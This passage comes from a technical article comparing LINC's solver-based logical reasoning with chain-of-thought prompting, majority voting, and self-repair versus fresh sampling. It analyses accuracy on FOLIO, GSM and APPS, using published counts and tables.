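Prover9 treats FourSides and FourSided as unrelated, so it can't conclude that all squares are shapes and returns "uncertain" instead of the correct answer, "true". Plain mistranslations also occurred, but rarely with GPT-4.

Both kinds of error remove information and seldom add anything false, so LINC errs toward "uncertain". With GPT-4 on FOLIO, its "true" and "false" verdicts were right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain-of-thought prompting. But it correctly answered only 60% of the questions whose answer was "true" or "false", compared with 75%. Over the 182 questions, that means LINC gave about 75 definite verdicts, 5 of them wrong, while chain-of-thought prompting gave about 107, 20 of them wrong. The extra verdicts from chain-of-thought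 prompting were therefore about 18 right and 15 wrong. A user who treats "uncertain" as no answer is better off with them only if the harm from a wrong verdict is less than about 1.2 times the benefit of a right one.

The two methods also often made mistakes on different questions. LINC alone was wrong on 29, chain-of-thought prompting alone on 24, and both on 21. Olausson and colleagues judged 16 of those 21 to be faulty or ambiguous. Agreement between the methods would be a useful condition for answering. Both were right on 108 of the 182 questions, so a system that answered only when they agreed would have answered at most 129, and at least 84% of its answers would have been right. This is a calculation from the published counts, not an experiment, and such a system would have to run both methods on every question.

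### When a vote corrects a misreading

Voting helps when the right reading is the most common one. Suppose nine translations run without errors, and each independently has a 70% chance of leading to the right answer. The majority is then right about 90% of the time. If the chance is 40% and the wrong translations all lead to the same wrong answer, the majority is right only 27% of the time, which is worse than using a single translation.

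Different mistakes can lead to the same wrong vote. Most of the translation errors in the table for the Rose question gave "unknown". If four translations are right and give "false", but five others each contain a different mistake and all give "unknown", the right answer loses by 5 to 4. This is less likely in arithmetic, where five different mistakes will usually produce five different numbers, so the right number wins with four votes.

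SatLM's results with sampling fit this explanation. When Ye and colleagues sampled 40 translations per question and took a vote, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 80.9% on GSM-SYS and from 71.8% to 84.8% on GSM. With one translation per question, SatLM had withheld only 7% of its GSM answers, so at least 6 of the 13 points gained there must have come from questions it had first answered wrongly. A repair loop triggered by solver faults would not have changed those answers.

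More samples don't help if the model always misreads the sentence. One FOLIO conclusion is that if Yuri isn't an American basketball player, then he plays basketball. GPT-4's translations all replaced "if … then" with "and". They differed on whether Yuri plays basketball, but none was right, so voting couldn't have picked the correct reading. A repair loop wouldn't have helped either, because the formulas are well-formed.

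Sometimes the samples disagree because the sentence is unclear. "Ben is either from The Simpsons or funny" may or may not allow Ben to be both, and the models translated such sentences inconsistently. A close vote is then a useful warning, but LINC reports the winner however narrow the margin. Requiring, say, seven votes out of ten would give it another way to abstain.

### The same design with small open models

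Bansal and colleagues used LINC's ten-sample vote with five open models to find out whether a solver makes answers less sensitive to odd wording. Their main test had 81 FOLIO questions, each in two versions. The second version replaced important nouns with implausible ones but kept the logic, so the right answers stayed the same. The table gives percent accuracy on the normal version, then on the odd one.

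| Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | LINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85.2 → 44.4 | 87.7 → 61.7 | 60.5 → 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.0 → 65.4 | 87.7 → 86.4 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 → 48.1 | 92.6 → 72.8 | 60.5 → 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.1 → 72.8 | 92.6 → 90.1 | 69.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.6 → 81.5 | 88.9 → 90.1 | 70.4 → 74.1 |

LINC's accuracy changed by less than 5 points with every model, a difference of at most four questions. This makes sense because Prover9 doesn't use the meanings of predicate names. Chain-of-thought prompting was still more accurate than LINC on the odd wording with all five models, so the stability is little reason to prefer LINC.

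Many of LINC's errors were again false "uncertain" verdicts. For example, if a model writes Dog in one premise and CuteDog in another, Prover9 can't infer that a cute dog is a dog. Bansal and colleagues tried to improve the translations by having the model write brief reasoning before each formula. On the full set of 204 FOLIO questions, this raised LINC's accuracy by 1 to 10 points, but LINC still scored below chain-of-thought prompting with every model.

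With Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 66.7% even though Prover9 rejected slightly more translations, 366 out of 2,040 instead of 341. Accuracy therefore almost certainly rose because the translations that ran were more faithful in meaning. The reasoning may explain only part of the improvement, because the new prompt also warned against predicates with overlapping meanings.

### Repair and fresh drafts at equal cost

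LINC makes ten model calls for every question. Logic-LM with GPT-4 averaged fewer than two per FOLIO question, even assuming that every failed program went through all three rewrites and that chain-of-thought prompting then answered the questions whose programs still failed. Their published accuracies therefore don't show which method is more accurate with the same number of calls.

Theo Olausson, one of LINC's lead authors, also led *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023, with Inala and colleagues), which compared repair with sampling again on ordinary programming problems that came with unit tests. In the repair condition, the model wrote some programs, then explained the fault in each one that failed and wrote one or more new versions. In the other condition, it wrote the same total number of programs from scratch. Either method succeeded on a problem if at least one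 program passed all the tests.

On 300 problems from APPS, a set of programming challenges, GPT-4 did best with many drafts and few repairs. Ten drafts with one repair each succeeded 1.05 times as often as 20 fresh programs. Two drafts with ten repairs each succeeded only 0.97 times as often as 22 fresh programs. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from repair, and only with the largest numbers of drafts, though it gained more on the hardest problems. The general pattern was the same when the comparison counted generated tokens instead of programs.

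Olausson, Inala and colleagues attribute the pattern to the variety of the first drafts. More drafts make it more likely that at least one is close enough to a correct program to be repaired. They also found that 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations for 40 of its own failing programs were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 from human programmers. When GPT-4 worked from the human explanations, 52.6% of its repairs passed the tests, compared with 33.3% when it worked from its own.

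A solver's message about a syntax error may be a better guide than such explanations, because the model doesn't have to find the fault itself. Repair could therefore work somewhat better on rejected formalizations than it did on programs that failed their tests. The models in the programming study all date from 2023, so the exact ratios may not hold for current models.

The larger difference is that unit tests can identify the right program, so the method succeeds if one program out of 20 passes. A solver can identify only the formalizations that run, and if only one of ten translations is right, it will usually lose LINC's vote. So the programming results are a better guide to how many formalizations will run than to how many will be right. In Dai and colleagues' Lean experiment, repair and fresh drafts produced the same share of correct statements.

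LINC's failures suggest that it would be reasonable to sample a second draft first and try repair only if the same error comes back. Most rejections are occasional slips, which a fresh draft can avoid without keeping the semantic errors of the draft that failed. On a few questions, the model repeats the same error in every draft, and there the solver's message is likely to help more than another draft.

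An experiment could compare repair with resampling by giving each method four calls per question to the same model. One method would write a draft and repair it up to three times, another would take a vote among four drafts, and a third would write two drafts and repair each once. Counting right, wrong and withheld answers separately would show which method is best, given how much worse a wrong answer is than a withheld one.
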